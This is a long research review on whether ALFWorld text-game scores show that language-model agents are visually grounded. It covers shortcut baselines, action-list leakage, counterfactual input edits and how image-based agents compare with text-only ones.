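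An admissible-action list can reveal a lot to an agent. If "heat egg 1 with microwave 1" appears on it, the game has already checked that the agent is holding the egg and standing in the right place. The simulator supplies no such list, and filling in every command template could produce thousands of options at a single step. The appendix doesn't explain how the agents chose commands in the simulator, so they may have scored zero because they had learned too little, or because the list they depended on was missing. Either way, success with the list didn't carry over to a setting without it. BUTLER had to write its own commands because the simulator has no list, but many later agents get one, including those in *HeMeR* (2026), where it averages about 30 commands per step.

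### What the team claimed about grounding

In their conference abstract, Shridhar and colleagues write that what BUTLER learns in text "corresponds directly to concrete, visually grounded actions", and they list "language grounding" among the paper's keywords. This is fair in one sense, because BUTLER's actions in the simulator depend on what the camera shows. A different image can produce a different sentence, which can lead to a different command.

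But BUTLER depends on the image only through its detector and controller. The text policy never receives an image, and it processes a sentence the same way whether it came from the camera or the simulator's records. Its score in the text games therefore measures the part of BUTLER that has no vision. The team also did not use counterfactual edits, such as swapping an apple for a tomato, to check whether the complete agent responded to the right things in the image.

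The ALFWorld paper's main claim is that practice in text prepares an agent for tasks in a simulated room. The results support this, though "generalizes well", the paper's phrase for the transfer to unseen rooms, is generous for an agent whose score fell from 35% to 10%. The paper doesn't claim that a high score in the text games is evidence of visual grounding, and it describes earlier text-only environments, including TextWorld, as "not grounded in visual or physical modalities".

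By 2023, Shridhar had become more doubtful about the design itself. In the thesis, Shridhar argues that some things are hard to put into words. For example, language can convey that dough for handmade noodles needs stretching, but not exactly how to stretch each piece. Shridhar also warns that a text-only policy can hardly correct a mistake in the description.

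## How much must an agent observe to succeed in the text version?

Shridhar's doubts were about what a written description leaves out. In *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) ask how much of the description an agent needs to read. They wrote a script that checks only whether the wanted object is at each place it visits, and it won all 134 unseen text games. A trained language-model agent could win three quarters of those games with every observation left blank. By then, researchers had been using the text games as a standard test of language-model agents for about four years.

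### From half of a benchmark to a standard test

*ReAct* (2022) gave PaLM-540B, a large Google language model, two worked examples for each type of task, with short written thoughts between the commands. The model completed 57% of the unseen games on average over six sets of examples, and 71% with the best set. Without the thoughts, its best result was 45%, while BUTLER's was 37%. *ReAct* describes one challenge built into the games as guessing where household items are likely to be, such as a desk lamp on a desk, shelf or dresser. Language models learn many such facts in training, so an agent can guess before it has observed anything. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later found that the method helped when someone had picked examples very close to the task.

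In *Reflexion* (2023), an agent that failed a game wrote notes on its mistake and played the game again. It completed 130 of the 134 games over 12 rounds, though on a second attempt it could already know which cupboards were empty. *AgentBench* (2023), a collection of tests for language-model agents, used the same 134 games as its household test. The trained agent in *ReAct Meets ActRe* (2024) completed 96% of them in a single attempt.

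In *WALL-E 2.0*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report that an agent that learns the game's rules from its own wrong predictions reached 98%. The human score of 91% in their results table comes from ALFRED, where people had to use the camera, so it doesn't show that the agent outperforms people. Zhou and colleagues explain elsewhere in the paper that a text agent "receives ground-truth information directly".

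Other teams used reinforcement learning. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, by having it play each training game eight times. The method, GiGPO, reinforces the attempts that score above the average of the eight. A win earns 10 points and a loss earns none, so if two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 2.5. In the simpler version of the method, each win counts as +7.5 and each loss as −2.5. GiGPO also finds moments when several attempts reached the same state and compares the results of the different commands tried there. This suits text, because two visits to the same empty drawer produce the same sentence. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that identical states may be hard to find when observations are noisy or differ slightly, as camera images usually do.

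The agent completed 14.8% of the games before training and 90.8% after. Two much larger models with no training on the games scored lower than the trained agent: GPT-4o completed 48.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 60.3%.

Scores in late 2026 are close to the maximum. *AttnSR* (2026) reports 97.8% on the unseen games from a single run, and *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) reports 96.1% with a 7-billion-parameter model. In *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model of that size reached 98.6%, compared with 98.1% for GiGPO after equally long training. This 0.5-point difference is less than one game in either test set.

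Models without training on the games can still do badly. In *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026), Gemma-4-26B, an open Google model, completed 20.1% of the games with ReAct-style prompting. It won 95.8% of the Pick & Place games but none of the Clean, Heat, Cool or Examine games. Since it could find objects and carry them to the right place, it may not have known the commands for the extra step those other games require. Training on the games would teach the model those commands, but might not teach it to read more carefully.

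Papers often describe the games as a test of how an agent deals with its surroundings. *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (2026) states that ALFWorld tests "long-horizon planning and tracking of action-conditioned state transitions", or following how each action changes the world. According to *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), tasks of this kind "require grounding language understanding in sequential environment interactions". *Multi²* (Park and Kwon, 2026), which uses ALFWorld as one of its three benchmarks, states that agents in interactive environments "must perceive changing states". *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites ALFWorld as an example of "embodied control". These descriptions seem natural because a person playing the game would read each reply before typing the next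 command. Chen and Chen tested whether a player needs to read the replies.

### A script that checks one fact per stop

Their script, Patrol, contains no language model. It works as follows:

1. For each type of object, Patrol has a table of how often that object lay in each type of receptacle in the training games.
2. It visits the receptacles in the room in that order, starting with the most likely, and opens any that are closed.
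3. At each stop, it checks whether the object is there. If not, it moves on.
4. When it finds the object, it runs a fixed sequence for the type of task. It takes the object, cleans, heats or cools it if necessary, and then puts it in its destination or switches on the lamp.

In a game where the goal was to clean a bowl and put it in a cabinet, Patrol looked in cabinets 6, 5 and 4, found a bowl in the third, and finished in ten steps. It won all the unseen games, in 9.7 steps on average, and 138 of the 140 seen games. ALFWorld's hand-written expert program, which uses the game's privileged state, completed only 90.3% of the unseen games and 83.6% of the seen ones.

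Patrol lost two games, one because it searched in a fixed order and the other because it didn't check the game's replies. In the first, the ladle was on the dining table, which the frequency table ranked behind 27 cabinets, and the script ran out of steps. In the second, the game rejected the command to go to a desk because Patrol was already at a drawer in the same location. Patrol never looked on the desk, where the missing CDs were.

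Patrol uses slightly more than "one fact per stop". It also needs the opening list of receptacles, the number in the object's name, and some way to tell which doors are closed. It has built-in knowledge that a language model would have to learn, such as the steps for heating an egg. A script that stops searching when it finds a bowl is using feedback, although Chen and Chen describe the games as solvable "open-loop", which usually means without feedback. They don't report a score for a script that checks nothing.

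Even so, Patrol succeeds without ever checking whether its commands worked or changing its plan. A high success rate therefore can't show that an agent does either.

In a real kitchen, an agent would need vision to learn the fact that Patrol checks. Treating a text score as evidence of visual grounding therefore has two separate problems. The text version doesn't test vision, however carefully an agent reads it, because the game names every object. Patrol also shows that an agent needs to read very little of the text to win. A designer could solve the second problem, for instance by hiding objects in places that no frequency table would predict, but the games would still not test vision.

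### How the list of commands reveals the object

Patrol can win without reading the observation. The agents that Feng and colleagues trained receive a list of admissible actions at every step, and this list contains the same fact.

The list contains only commands whose conditions hold, and "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" works only if bowl 1 is in cabinet 4. When an agent with empty hands is standing at the open cabinet, it can therefore tell whether the bowl is there by checking the list for that command, without using the observation text.

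Feng and colleagues print a prompt that shows the duplication clearly. The goal is to clean a mug. The observation names seven things on a dining table, including a cup and a spoon, and the list of commands includes a "take" command for each. An agent could tell from either one that there is no mug on the table.

Chen and Chen wrote a second version of Patrol that reads only the list, and it also won all 134 unseen games. They then added decoys, so that the list at every receptacle included an option to take the target object. The list-reading version's win rate fell to 18.7%, and to zero on the tasks that involve heating something or moving two objects. The version that reads observations still won every game.

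In a complete game that Feng and colleagues published, the list of available commands may have helped a trained agent recover from its own mistake. The agent picks up an egg and carries it to the microwave, but then writes that the egg is still on the countertop. It then notes that "heat egg 1 with microwave 1" is available and correctly gives that command. This is only one game, but it shows that an agent can give the right command while being wrong about where things are.

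Other teams also supply the list of available actions. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) uses the prompt from Feng and colleagues' software unchanged, and the agent in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) receives the list every turn. *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful* (2025) reports that providing valid actions changed success rates by roughly 10–20% on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, another text game. Scores with and without the list are therefore not directly comparable.

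### Measuring which input an agent reads

Patrol shows how little the games require, but a trained agent might read more than it needs to. To find out, Chen and Chen developed a set of tests called LOOKOUT and ran it on six agents. One part of it stops a game at a particular step and makes a counterfactual edit to the observation, the action list or both. It then compares the agent's next command with and without the edit, using a measure called responsiveness:

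R_e = σ_e [π(A_e | xᵉ) − π(A_e | x)]

Here x is the agent's original input and xᵉ is that input after edit e. A_e is the action the edit makes right or wrong, and π(A_e | x) is the probability that the agent chooses it. The sign σ_e is +1 if the edit should make the action more likely and −1 if less likely. A responsiveness of 1 means the agent follows the edit completely, and 0 means it ignores the edit.

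Suppose an agent has just opened cabinet 4 and found no bowl. The edit adds "bowl 1" to the observation, so A_e is "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" and σ_e is +1. Chen and Chen sample eight responses to each input. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent takes the bowl in six of the eight responses to the edited input and in none of the eight to the original. Then R_e = 6/8 − 0/8 = 0.75. If another edit removes a bowl, σ_e is −1. If the agent then goes from taking the bowl in seven responses to taking it in one, R_e = −(1/8 − 7/8), which is also 0.75.

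Each edit adds the target object, removes it, shows a closed receptacle as open and empty, or replaces the reply to a successful command with "Nothing happens." The complete set has 6,494 prompts, based on 1,376 moments from games that the expert program won.

GiGPO-7B, the 7-billion-parameter agent that Feng and colleagues released, had an average responsiveness of 0.50 to edits of the observation, 0.25 to edits of the list, and 0.69 when both changed together. A 1.5-billion-parameter agent trained with the same method relied more on the list, and its responsiveness was 0.24 for the observation and 0.44 for the list. As a control, Chen and Chen added irrelevant objects and reordered the list. These edits changed GiGPO-7B's actions about as much as sampling again from the same input did, so the agent passed this half of the test.

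GiGPO-7B's responsiveness differed greatly between kinds of edit. It was only 0.03 when both the observation and the list indicated that a successful command had failed. Since the average across all four kinds was 0.69, the other three must have averaged about 0.91. The agent therefore responds strongly to where the object is and whether a door is closed, but almost completely ignores a report that its last command failed.

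### Blank observations, decoys and false hints

LOOKOUT also runs complete games under altered conditions. The table gives percentage success rates on the 134 unseen games. GRPO, an earlier reinforcement-learning method, compares whole attempts but not individual steps.

| Agent | Normal | Blank observations | Decoy list | Both | 30% of object commands fail | False hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
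| GiGPO-7B | 91.8 | 74.6 | 83.6 | 23.9 | 87.3 | 64.9 |
| GiGPO-1.5B | 79.1 | 52.2 | 61.2 | 25.4 | 67.2 | 61.9 |
| GRPO-1.5B | 60.5 | 18.7 | 49.3 | 6.7 | 52.2 | 38.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, not trained on the games | 18.7 | 9.7 | 19.4 | 8.2 | 10.4 | 3.0 |

GiGPO-7B won 123 games with normal observations and the true list. It won 100 when only the observations were blanked and 112 when only the list was replaced with a decoy. With both changes, it lost most games, winning only 32. One unaltered input was therefore enough to win most games. The 32 wins don't show how the agent would do with no information, because the decoy list adds false "take" commands but keeps the true entries. The agent could still learn from it which receptacles were in the room, for example.

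By contrast, GRPO-1.5B lost more than two thirds of its wins when its observations were blank, so training on the games doesn't always produce an agent that can manage with the list alone. GiGPO-1.5B responded more to single edits of the list, yet it lost 27 points with blank observations and only 18 with the decoy list. This may be because blanking every observation removes much more than the name of one object.

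For the false-hint test, Chen and Chen added a sentence to the task naming a receptacle that didn't contain the object. GiGPO-7B went there first in every unseen game, which was reasonable because an agent should usually believe its instructions. It would have lost only a few steps if it had then returned to its normal search, but its wins fell from 123 to 87. With a true hint, it won 133 games.

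When commands failed at random, the game returned "Nothing happens." Patrol, which doesn't check replies, won only 33.6% of games. With an added rule to repeat any command that got this reply, it won every game again, taking fewer than two extra steps on average. GiGPO-7B repeated only 13 of 403 failed commands. It still won 87.3% of games because it detected the failure later, when the next command it needed wasn't possible. This took 7.4 extra steps per game.

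*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) examined how a GiGPO agent responds to failure in unaltered games, where a command fails only if its conditions aren't met. The agent recovered from 88.9% of these failures, but 19 of the 37 failures were exact repeats of a command that had already failed. The sample is small, but the result fits Chen and Chen's finding. The agent rarely retried in their test, where retrying would have worked, but sometimes repeated a command in the unaltered games that was bound to fail again.

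### Could unfamiliar inputs explain the results?

The agents never encountered blank observations, decoys or random failures in training. Chen and Chen acknowledge that an agent may do badly under these conditions just because they are new, and they suggest training an agent on altered games to find out. This possibility weakens the evidence from falling scores, such as the 27-point loss after a false hint, but not the evidence from the 100 games that GiGPO-7B won with blank observations, because unfamiliar input should make an agent do worse.

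Training may also explain why the agent ignores reports of failure. In the ordinary games, the agent chooses from a list of commands whose conditions are already met, and these commands always work, so it had little reason to learn to check the reply. An agent trained with a gripper that sometimes slipped might learn to check.

All six agents are Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, and each played each game once. Larger models, or agents trained without the list, may read their inputs differently. Patrol's result doesn't depend on any model, so it limits what a success rate can show for any agent. But it doesn't show how a particular agent wins, since an agent could win the same games by reading every word. Patrol also benefits from the similarity of ALFWorld's rooms and would do worse in homes where people kept things in less predictable places.

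Chen and Chen also removed the list completely, and every agent then scored zero. These zeros are weak evidence about whether the agents read their observations, because the list had supplied the spelling of the commands as well as the location of the object. Without it, GiGPO-7B wrote commands such as "go to coffee table 1", when the game accepts only "coffeetable 1".

The blind agent that Shridhar and colleagues tested in 2020 completed no tasks, while GiGPO-7B won 74.6% of games with blank observations. But GiGPO-7B still had a list naming every receptacle and, at each stop, the objects it could take, whereas the 2020 agent had neither a description nor a list. An agent does need some information about the room, but in the text games it can get that information from the list without reading the observations.

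### Text games without words

Researchers had already found a similar problem in older text games. In *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021) studied an agent that learned to play 12 text adventures, including *Zork I*. They replaced every observation and command with a hash, a number computed from the text, so "open trap" became 0x16bb. Sentences that differed by one word got unrelated hashes, so the agent could tell situations apart but couldn't use the meaning of the words.

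The agent earned 25% of the available points on average without the words, which a person could hardly play without, compared with 21% when it had them. When it had words but observed only the name of its current location, it earned 12%. The agent therefore needed to tell situations apart, but not to understand them.

This was possible because the team trained and tested the agent on the same games, so it could memorise which command had worked in which situation. The agent also had a list of valid commands. Yao and colleagues pointed out that such a list reveals information about the game, because "unlock box" is valid only if there is a locked box. They recommended testing agents on new games and making them write their own commands.

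ALFWorld's unseen games follow the first recommendation, but the new rooms are too similar to the old ones for that to be enough. Although Patrol can't memorise a room it has never visited, it can still use a frequency table from other rooms.

Meaning did matter when the game changed more. Yao and colleagues trained the agent's text-processing component on *Zork I* and reused it in *Zork III*. A version designed to retain more of the text's meaning scored about 1 point there, while the hashed version scored about 0.3. *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games* (2022) later concluded that the role of language understanding is "not black-or-white", and that agents could benefit from combining representations that carry meaning with ones that don't.

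### Agents that overlook other inputs

Work from 2026 has found related failures in other tasks and in larger models. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, studied the reasoning that agents write before they act. Researchers often measure how varied this reasoning is in order to check that training is going well. Wang and colleagues split the total variety, H(Z), into two parts:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

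The variety in an agent's reasoning, Z, has two parts: I(X; Z), which depends on the input X, and H(Z | X), which remains when the input stays the same. The usual measure captures only the second part, so it can miss what Wang and colleagues call template collapse, where an agent writes varied reasoning that has little to do with its situation. To detect it, they calculate how likely the model would have been to write a piece of reasoning after each of a set of inputs. With 64 inputs, reasoning unrelated to its input would match the right one only by chance, or 1.56% of the time.

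Agents may also skip looking. *ACCORD* (2026) examined failed attempts by GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, in ALFWorld and in AppWorld, a set of tasks that use everyday apps. In one pattern it describes, an agent finds a relevant document but guesses its contents instead of reading it.

*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would use an unexpected discovery. In AppWorld, agents saw documentation for a command that "returns the complete solution to this task" in over 90% of attempts, but used it in fewer than 7%. Some agents may have avoided the command because using it looked like cheating, so this result is weaker evidence of poor reading than it appears.

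Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, removed the task instead of the observation. They took 150 moments from ALFWorld games, replaced the task with "xxxx", and told the models they could ask for clarification. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol issued a game command in 81.3% of its responses. It issued one in 99.7% of responses when the situation suggested an obvious next step, such as putting down an object it was carrying, and in 28.9% when it faced an open choice.

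The situation strongly affected whether these models acted, so they were not ignoring the room. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned seven smaller models on recorded games and measured how much attention weight the models gave to each part of the input. During training, the weight on the current observation rose and the weight on the task fell. The models also became more likely to repeat the recorded action when the team changed the task to one that the action didn't suit. Having the models write out the task first didn't fix this. In one case, a trained model correctly restated that it had to put two phones in a safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

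## What is a text-only test still good for?

A text-only test lets researchers study an agent's planning, search and memory without errors of vision, though it can't show that the agent can use camera images. A planner that does well in text should also be useful to a robot if a separate vision system can write the descriptions. Language models may also know more about how things look and feel than their lack of visual input suggests, because people have written a great deal about it.

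### Planning without errors of vision

In *Embodied Agent Interface*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark that deliberately leaves out vision. They took tasks from two household simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR, and gave 18 language models the starting state as a list of facts, such as is-open(cabinet1). They tested four skills one at a time, using existing data or ordinary software for the parts the model wasn't doing.

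| Skill | What the model writes | An example of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Goal interpretation | The facts that should be true at the end | Including an open freezer in the goal of drinking water |
| Subgoal decomposition | The intermediate states, in order | Adding a step for something the agent has already achieved |
| Action sequencing | The complete list of actions | Taking an object out of a closed box |
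| Transition modelling | What each action requires and changes | Forgetting that people hold a toothbrush while brushing their teeth |

The mistake with the closed box shows why isolation is useful. If an agent with a camera had made it, we couldn't tell whether the agent had failed to see that the box was closed or had failed to realise that this mattered. Here the input included the fact that the box was closed, so the mistake was one of planning. GPT-4o left out a necessary step in 36% of its action sequences for BEHAVIOR and completed 47% of the tasks. o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, left out a necessary step in 6% of its sequences and completed 81% of the tasks.

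Some mistakes came from the way people write. When the task was to serve a meal, every model put the chicken on the table instead of on a plate, a mistake that a better camera wouldn't correct. The models probably did this because people say "put the chicken on the table" and take the plate for granted.

A low score on a text-only test is useful evidence, because an agent that can't make a workable plan from a correct description will probably fail with a camera too. There are exceptions, such as an agent that chooses the right action but misspells the command, or a task where an image would show something the description leaves out.

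A high score is harder to interpret, because it is evidence of a skill only if the tasks require that skill. The Patrol script won every unseen ALFWorld game with a frequency table and a few fixed routines, although the games appear to test planning, search and memory. Li and colleagues' benchmark requires more planning, because a model must write the whole sequence in advance, and the BEHAVIOR sequences average 14.6 steps. It gives the model the state of the room at the start, so less searching is needed. Li and colleagues leave sensory input, memory and navigation to future work.

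### Adding vision later

Shridhar and colleagues say researchers can upgrade BUTLER's parts independently. Someone with a better object detector could install it without retraining the text agent. On this view, the text score predicts how well the whole agent will do once its vision is good enough.

The forecast depends on the vision system supplying the same information as the text-only test. BUTLER's sentences leave out colour, so if someone asked for the red mug in a room with two mugs, even a perfect planner would have to guess.

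Lin, Huang and colleagues (2022) faced a similar limit in *On Grounded Planning for Embodied Tasks with Language Models* when they turned ALFRED rooms into tables of objects. The simulator could supply each object's size and properties, such as whether it opens. But their language models could read only a limited amount of text, so they kept only each object's type, position, rotation and container. As in ALFWorld, a planner can't tell whether a pot will fit in a microwave, and a better planner or camera wouldn't help, because the format doesn't include the objects' sizes.

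Even a complete description has to be right at every step. Suppose that a task has n steps, that the vision system describes the scene correctly with probability p at each one, that errors are independent, and that a single error ruins the attempt. If the planner succeeds with probability q when every description is correct, the whole agent succeeds with probability

P = q × pⁿ

With a perfect planner (q = 1), the success rates are as follows:

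| Correct perception at each step | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59.9% | 7.7% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% |

A vision system that is right 95% of the time at each step would ruin four in ten attempts at a ten-step task. With a planner that scores 90% in text, the ten-step figures fall to about 54% and 81%. The 50-step column matches the average length of an ALFRED demonstration, although an agent may not need a new description for every small movement.

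Real errors are rarely independent. A detector that fails to recognise an oddly shaped mug will probably fail on that mug every time. When errors cluster like this, more attempts are free of errors for the same average error rate, but a second look is less likely to help.

An agent may also recover from some perception errors. If it noticed and corrected half of them, its success rate over ten steps at 95% accuracy per step would rise from 60% to 78%. But correcting them is partly the planner's job, and a planner can't practice this in ALFWorld, because the descriptions there are never wrong. GiGPO-7B almost completely ignored reports that a command had failed, so it might do much worse with a real detector than the formula predicts. A better test of a planner would add errors to the text that match a real vision system's errors in kind and frequency.

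*ViPlan* (2025) tested the modular design directly. In the modular version, a classical planning program made the plan and a vision-language model checked the relevant facts against images. In the alternative, the vision-language model did the planning itself. The modular version scored 46% against 9% in Blocksworld, a simple world of stacked blocks, but only 5% in household tasks, where the alternative did better. *ViPlan* attributes the difference to how reliably the models could read the images. A classical planner rarely makes a mistake when its facts are correct, so testing it alone would not have revealed the poor performance in household tasks.

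### What language models know about how things look and feel

A language model might depend less on a camera if it had already learned about colour, space and touch from text. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) argues for a philosophical version of this idea, that meaning can come from the relations between a system's internal states. Several experiments have tested whether those relations match the ones people perceive.

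Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, used the names that 51 people had given to 330 colour chips to place each colour word in CIELAB, a colour space in which distance reflects how different two colours look. They then compared the positions of the 18 most common words with the words' representations in BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three language models trained only on text.

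One test measured whether words for similar colours also had similar representations. The best rank correlation was 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match, and most were lower. Shuffling the colours left no significant correlation. In another test, a linear formula predicted a chip's colour from the representations of the words people had used for it. It explained about 75 percentage points more of the variation than it did with shuffled colours. With simple counts of which words appear near each colour word, the gain was still 70 to 72 points. Much of this information is therefore available from ordinary word use, without a large model.

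Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a model could apply such knowledge to a new situation. They prompted GPT-3 with 20 small grids of zeros, each containing a single 1 and labelled with a word such as "left" or "top", and asked it to label a new grid. It was right 45% of the time, compared with 16% for guessing among the six words. To check that it wasn't repeating memorised examples, they consistently swapped opposite words, so that "left" meant right. The score barely changed, at 44%, but fell to 16% when they assigned the words at random.

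In a harder version, GPT-3 saw examples of some compass directions, such as north and east, and had to name others, such as south and west. It scored 30%, against 13% for guessing. The much smaller GPT-2 models scored close to chance. GPT-3 had evidently learned how these words relate to each other and could sometimes map the whole set onto a new space. But the grids were text, which Patel and Pavlick acknowledge as a major limitation, so the task is closer to reading an ALFWorld description than to interpreting camera images.

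The results are weaker for the senses and the body. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025, *Nature Human Behaviour*) compared human and model ratings of about 4,442 words. People rated, for example, how much they experience a flower by smelling it or through actions of the hand, as well as qualities such as size and emotional arousal. For each model and each kind of rating, the team checked whether the model agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with each other.

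| Kind of rating | Comparisons in which the model matched human agreement |
|---|---|
| Not directly about senses or movement | 16 of 28 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 |

All six matches on senses and movement came from GPT-4, which was trained on images as well as text. GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which were trained only on text, had none in 22 comparisons. GPT-4 also improved most over GPT-3.5 on the ratings most closely related to vision. Training on images may explain this, but the two models differ in other ways. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4, so training on images can't be the only way to improve.

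It is also unclear how much such ratings have to do with perception. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that can accept images. Its ratings of how strongly people experience things by sight initially had a correlation of −0.08 with human ratings. After further training on human ratings of other words, its correlations exceeded 0.8 on seven of the eleven senses and body parts. This training made the model better at predicting what people report but gave it no new sensory experience. Training on the same subject in a question-and-answer format gave much smaller gains.

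The best support for the defence comes from models that later receive a vision system. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, trained language models on different kinds of text, connected them to an image encoder and gave them relatively little training on images. Text rich in reasoning, such as code and mathematics, improved the models' later reasoning about images, so what a model learns from text can help it use a camera. Their perception of what was in an image depended more on the encoder and the image training.

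### Knowing about mugs and seeing this one

Even a model that knew everything people have written about mugs wouldn't know whether a particular cabinet contains one. Suppose 30% of kitchens have a mug in the cabinet next to the sink. An agent that knows this can use it to decide where to search first. When the agent opens the cabinet, its estimate should move from 30% to nearly 0% or 100%, and only observing that cabinet can produce that change.

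A counterfactual edit can separate the two kinds of knowledge. If someone takes the mug out of the cabinet, an agent relying only on general facts about kitchens will still look for it there.

A model can still score respectably using only general knowledge. Lin and colleagues trained BART-large, a language model from 2019, to write household plans from the goal alone, with no information about the room. In unseen rooms, it scored 0.41 on a measure of how well a plan's key actions match those in a human-written plan. Adding the table of objects raised this only to 0.44, but a version with earlier training on tables reached 0.64. A model can guess that moving a teapot will involve picking it up and putting it down, but it needs information about the particular kitchen to know that the stove is on the right.

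### What to claim from a text-only score

A text-only score can support claims about what an agent does with a description, if the tasks require the skill in question. A claim is misleading if its wording suggests that the agent produced the description itself.

| Supported by a good text-only score | Overstated |
|---|---|
| The agent completes household tasks in a text game that names the objects. | The agent perceives its surroundings. |
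| Given a correct list of facts, the model writes plans that work in the simulator. | The model can plan for a robot in a real kitchen. |
| The agent copes with new arrangements of familiar types of object. | The agent copes with unfamiliar homes. |
| The agent uses the text it receives, as edits to that text confirm. | The agent is visually grounded. |

Lin and colleagues write that they encode object tables "to enable the LMs to perceive an environment", although they acknowledge in their abstract that language models can't perceive through vision. The models' plans are "grounded" in the sense that they fit a particular room, but the information about that room comes from the simulator's records.

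Choi, Kim and Woo (2025), in *NeSyPr*, describe their method as "embodied reasoning" that is well suited to physical systems with limited computing power. They tested it on ALFWorld, VirtualHome and a set of planning problems, and they state that the observations were symbolic. Their method cut planning time by more than 90% compared with one large-model method, which is relevant to a robot with a small computer. To show that it suits physical systems, they would also need to test it with sensor observations.

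## Why do scores fall when images replace the text?

The best text agents complete more than 90% of ALFWorld's games, while several vision-language agents with 7 billion parameters complete about 15% of the tasks from images. Poor visual perception explains some of the difference. But images also leave out facts that the text supplies, the simulator sometimes fails, and the text and image agents have had very different training. BUTLER's drop from 35% to 10% already had several causes, and the causes are even harder to separate in the newer results.

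### Two image agents, at 82% and 17%

*Embodied Multi-Modal Agent trained by an LLM from a Parallel TextWorld* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the highest scores for an agent working from images. The agent, EMMA, completed 82% of 134 tasks in new rooms. InstructBLIP, the vision-language model inside EMMA, completed 22% when trained only on expert demonstrations.

Both started by copying 15,247 episodes from a scripted planner that had the simulator's complete record of the room. EMMA then practised for twelve rounds with a teacher, text-davinci-003, an OpenAI language model from 2022. At each step, EMMA received an image and chose an action. A program turned the simulator's record of the same moment into text, and the teacher used that text to choose the action it would have taken. The teacher also wrote notes on EMMA's mistakes and used them to give better advice in the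 next round.

Training taught EMMA to prefer the teacher's action a* to its own action a, given the image s. It maximised

log σ( β log [π(a* | s) / π₀(a* | s)] − β log [π(a | s) / π₀(a | s)] )

Here π is EMMA's current policy, π₀ is its policy just after copying the demonstrations, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The expression rises when the teacher's action becomes more likely than it was under π₀, or when EMMA's own action becomes less likely. The constant β controls how far π can move from π₀.

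In this training, Yang and colleagues adjusted only the layer that passes image features from the image encoder to the language model. The extra 60 points came with the same encoder, so InstructBLIP's 22% wasn't the limit of what that encoder could support.

It is less clear how much EMMA's success depends on its images. When the team cropped random parts of them, EMMA's success rate held up much better than that of Reflexion, a text agent, did when random words replaced parts of its text. The team suggests that the encoder filters out visual noise. But an agent that made little use of its images would also hold up well, and the paper has no blind baseline for EMMA. The paper also doesn't clearly state which tasks the twelve rounds used. If they included the 134 test tasks, EMMA had already received expert help on them. It still completed 68% when the team replaced the template instructions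 with human-written ones, so it hadn't just memorised the wording.

*GTR* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower score for a model of similar size. ALFWorld can supply a written description of the scene with each image, and earlier teams had used both. *GTR* removed the description because models often relied on it and neglected the image. Its agent, based on LLaVA-7B, received the image and a list of its past actions and completed 17% of the tasks.

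GTR also uses a teacher, GPT-4o, which looks at the agent's image, checks its written reasoning at each step, and corrects mistakes about what is in view or what to do next. The agent learns to copy the corrected reasoning, while rewards shape its actions. A follow-up, *GTR-Turbo* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), replaced GPT-4o with a model made by merging the agent's own earlier versions. Two variants based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B completed 12% and 15% of the tasks, compared with 16% for GTR on the same model. GPT-4o completed 42% when it acted as the agent itself, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B completed 32%. The trained agents' scores are the highest points on their training curves, so they slightly overstate performance.

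Neither EMMA nor GTR's agent received a description of the scene at test time, so access to one can't explain the difference between 82% and 17%. Their training was very different, though.

| | EMMA | GTR |
|---|---|---|
| Starting examples | 15,247 episodes from a planner with the simulator's full record | One pass through a dataset with labels from GPT-4V |
| Teacher | A language model reading text from the simulator's record | GPT-4o looking at the image |
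| What the teacher supplies | Better actions | Corrected reasoning |
| Practice | Twelve rounds, with up to 30 steps per episode | 5,000 steps, enough for 100 episodes of 50 steps |

EMMA's teacher had an accurate description of the room. Reflexion, which works in much the same way as that teacher, completed 91% of the text games in EMMA's comparison. In GTR, GPT-4o had to interpret the image itself. It completes only 42% of the tasks that way, so many of its corrections may have been wrong. GTR's setup is closer to what a robot could use in a real home, where nobody can supply a perfect description of the room.

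The teacher probably mattered more than the starting examples, since EMMA's score fell only slightly when Yang and colleagues skipped the copying stage. The amount of practice may matter too. VIPER, which Aissi and colleagues built from a captioning model and a language model, practised for about 500,000 steps, a hundred times as many as GTR, and completed 75% of the tasks. Expert demonstrations were the only help it needed from the simulator's record. But no team has changed these conditions one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

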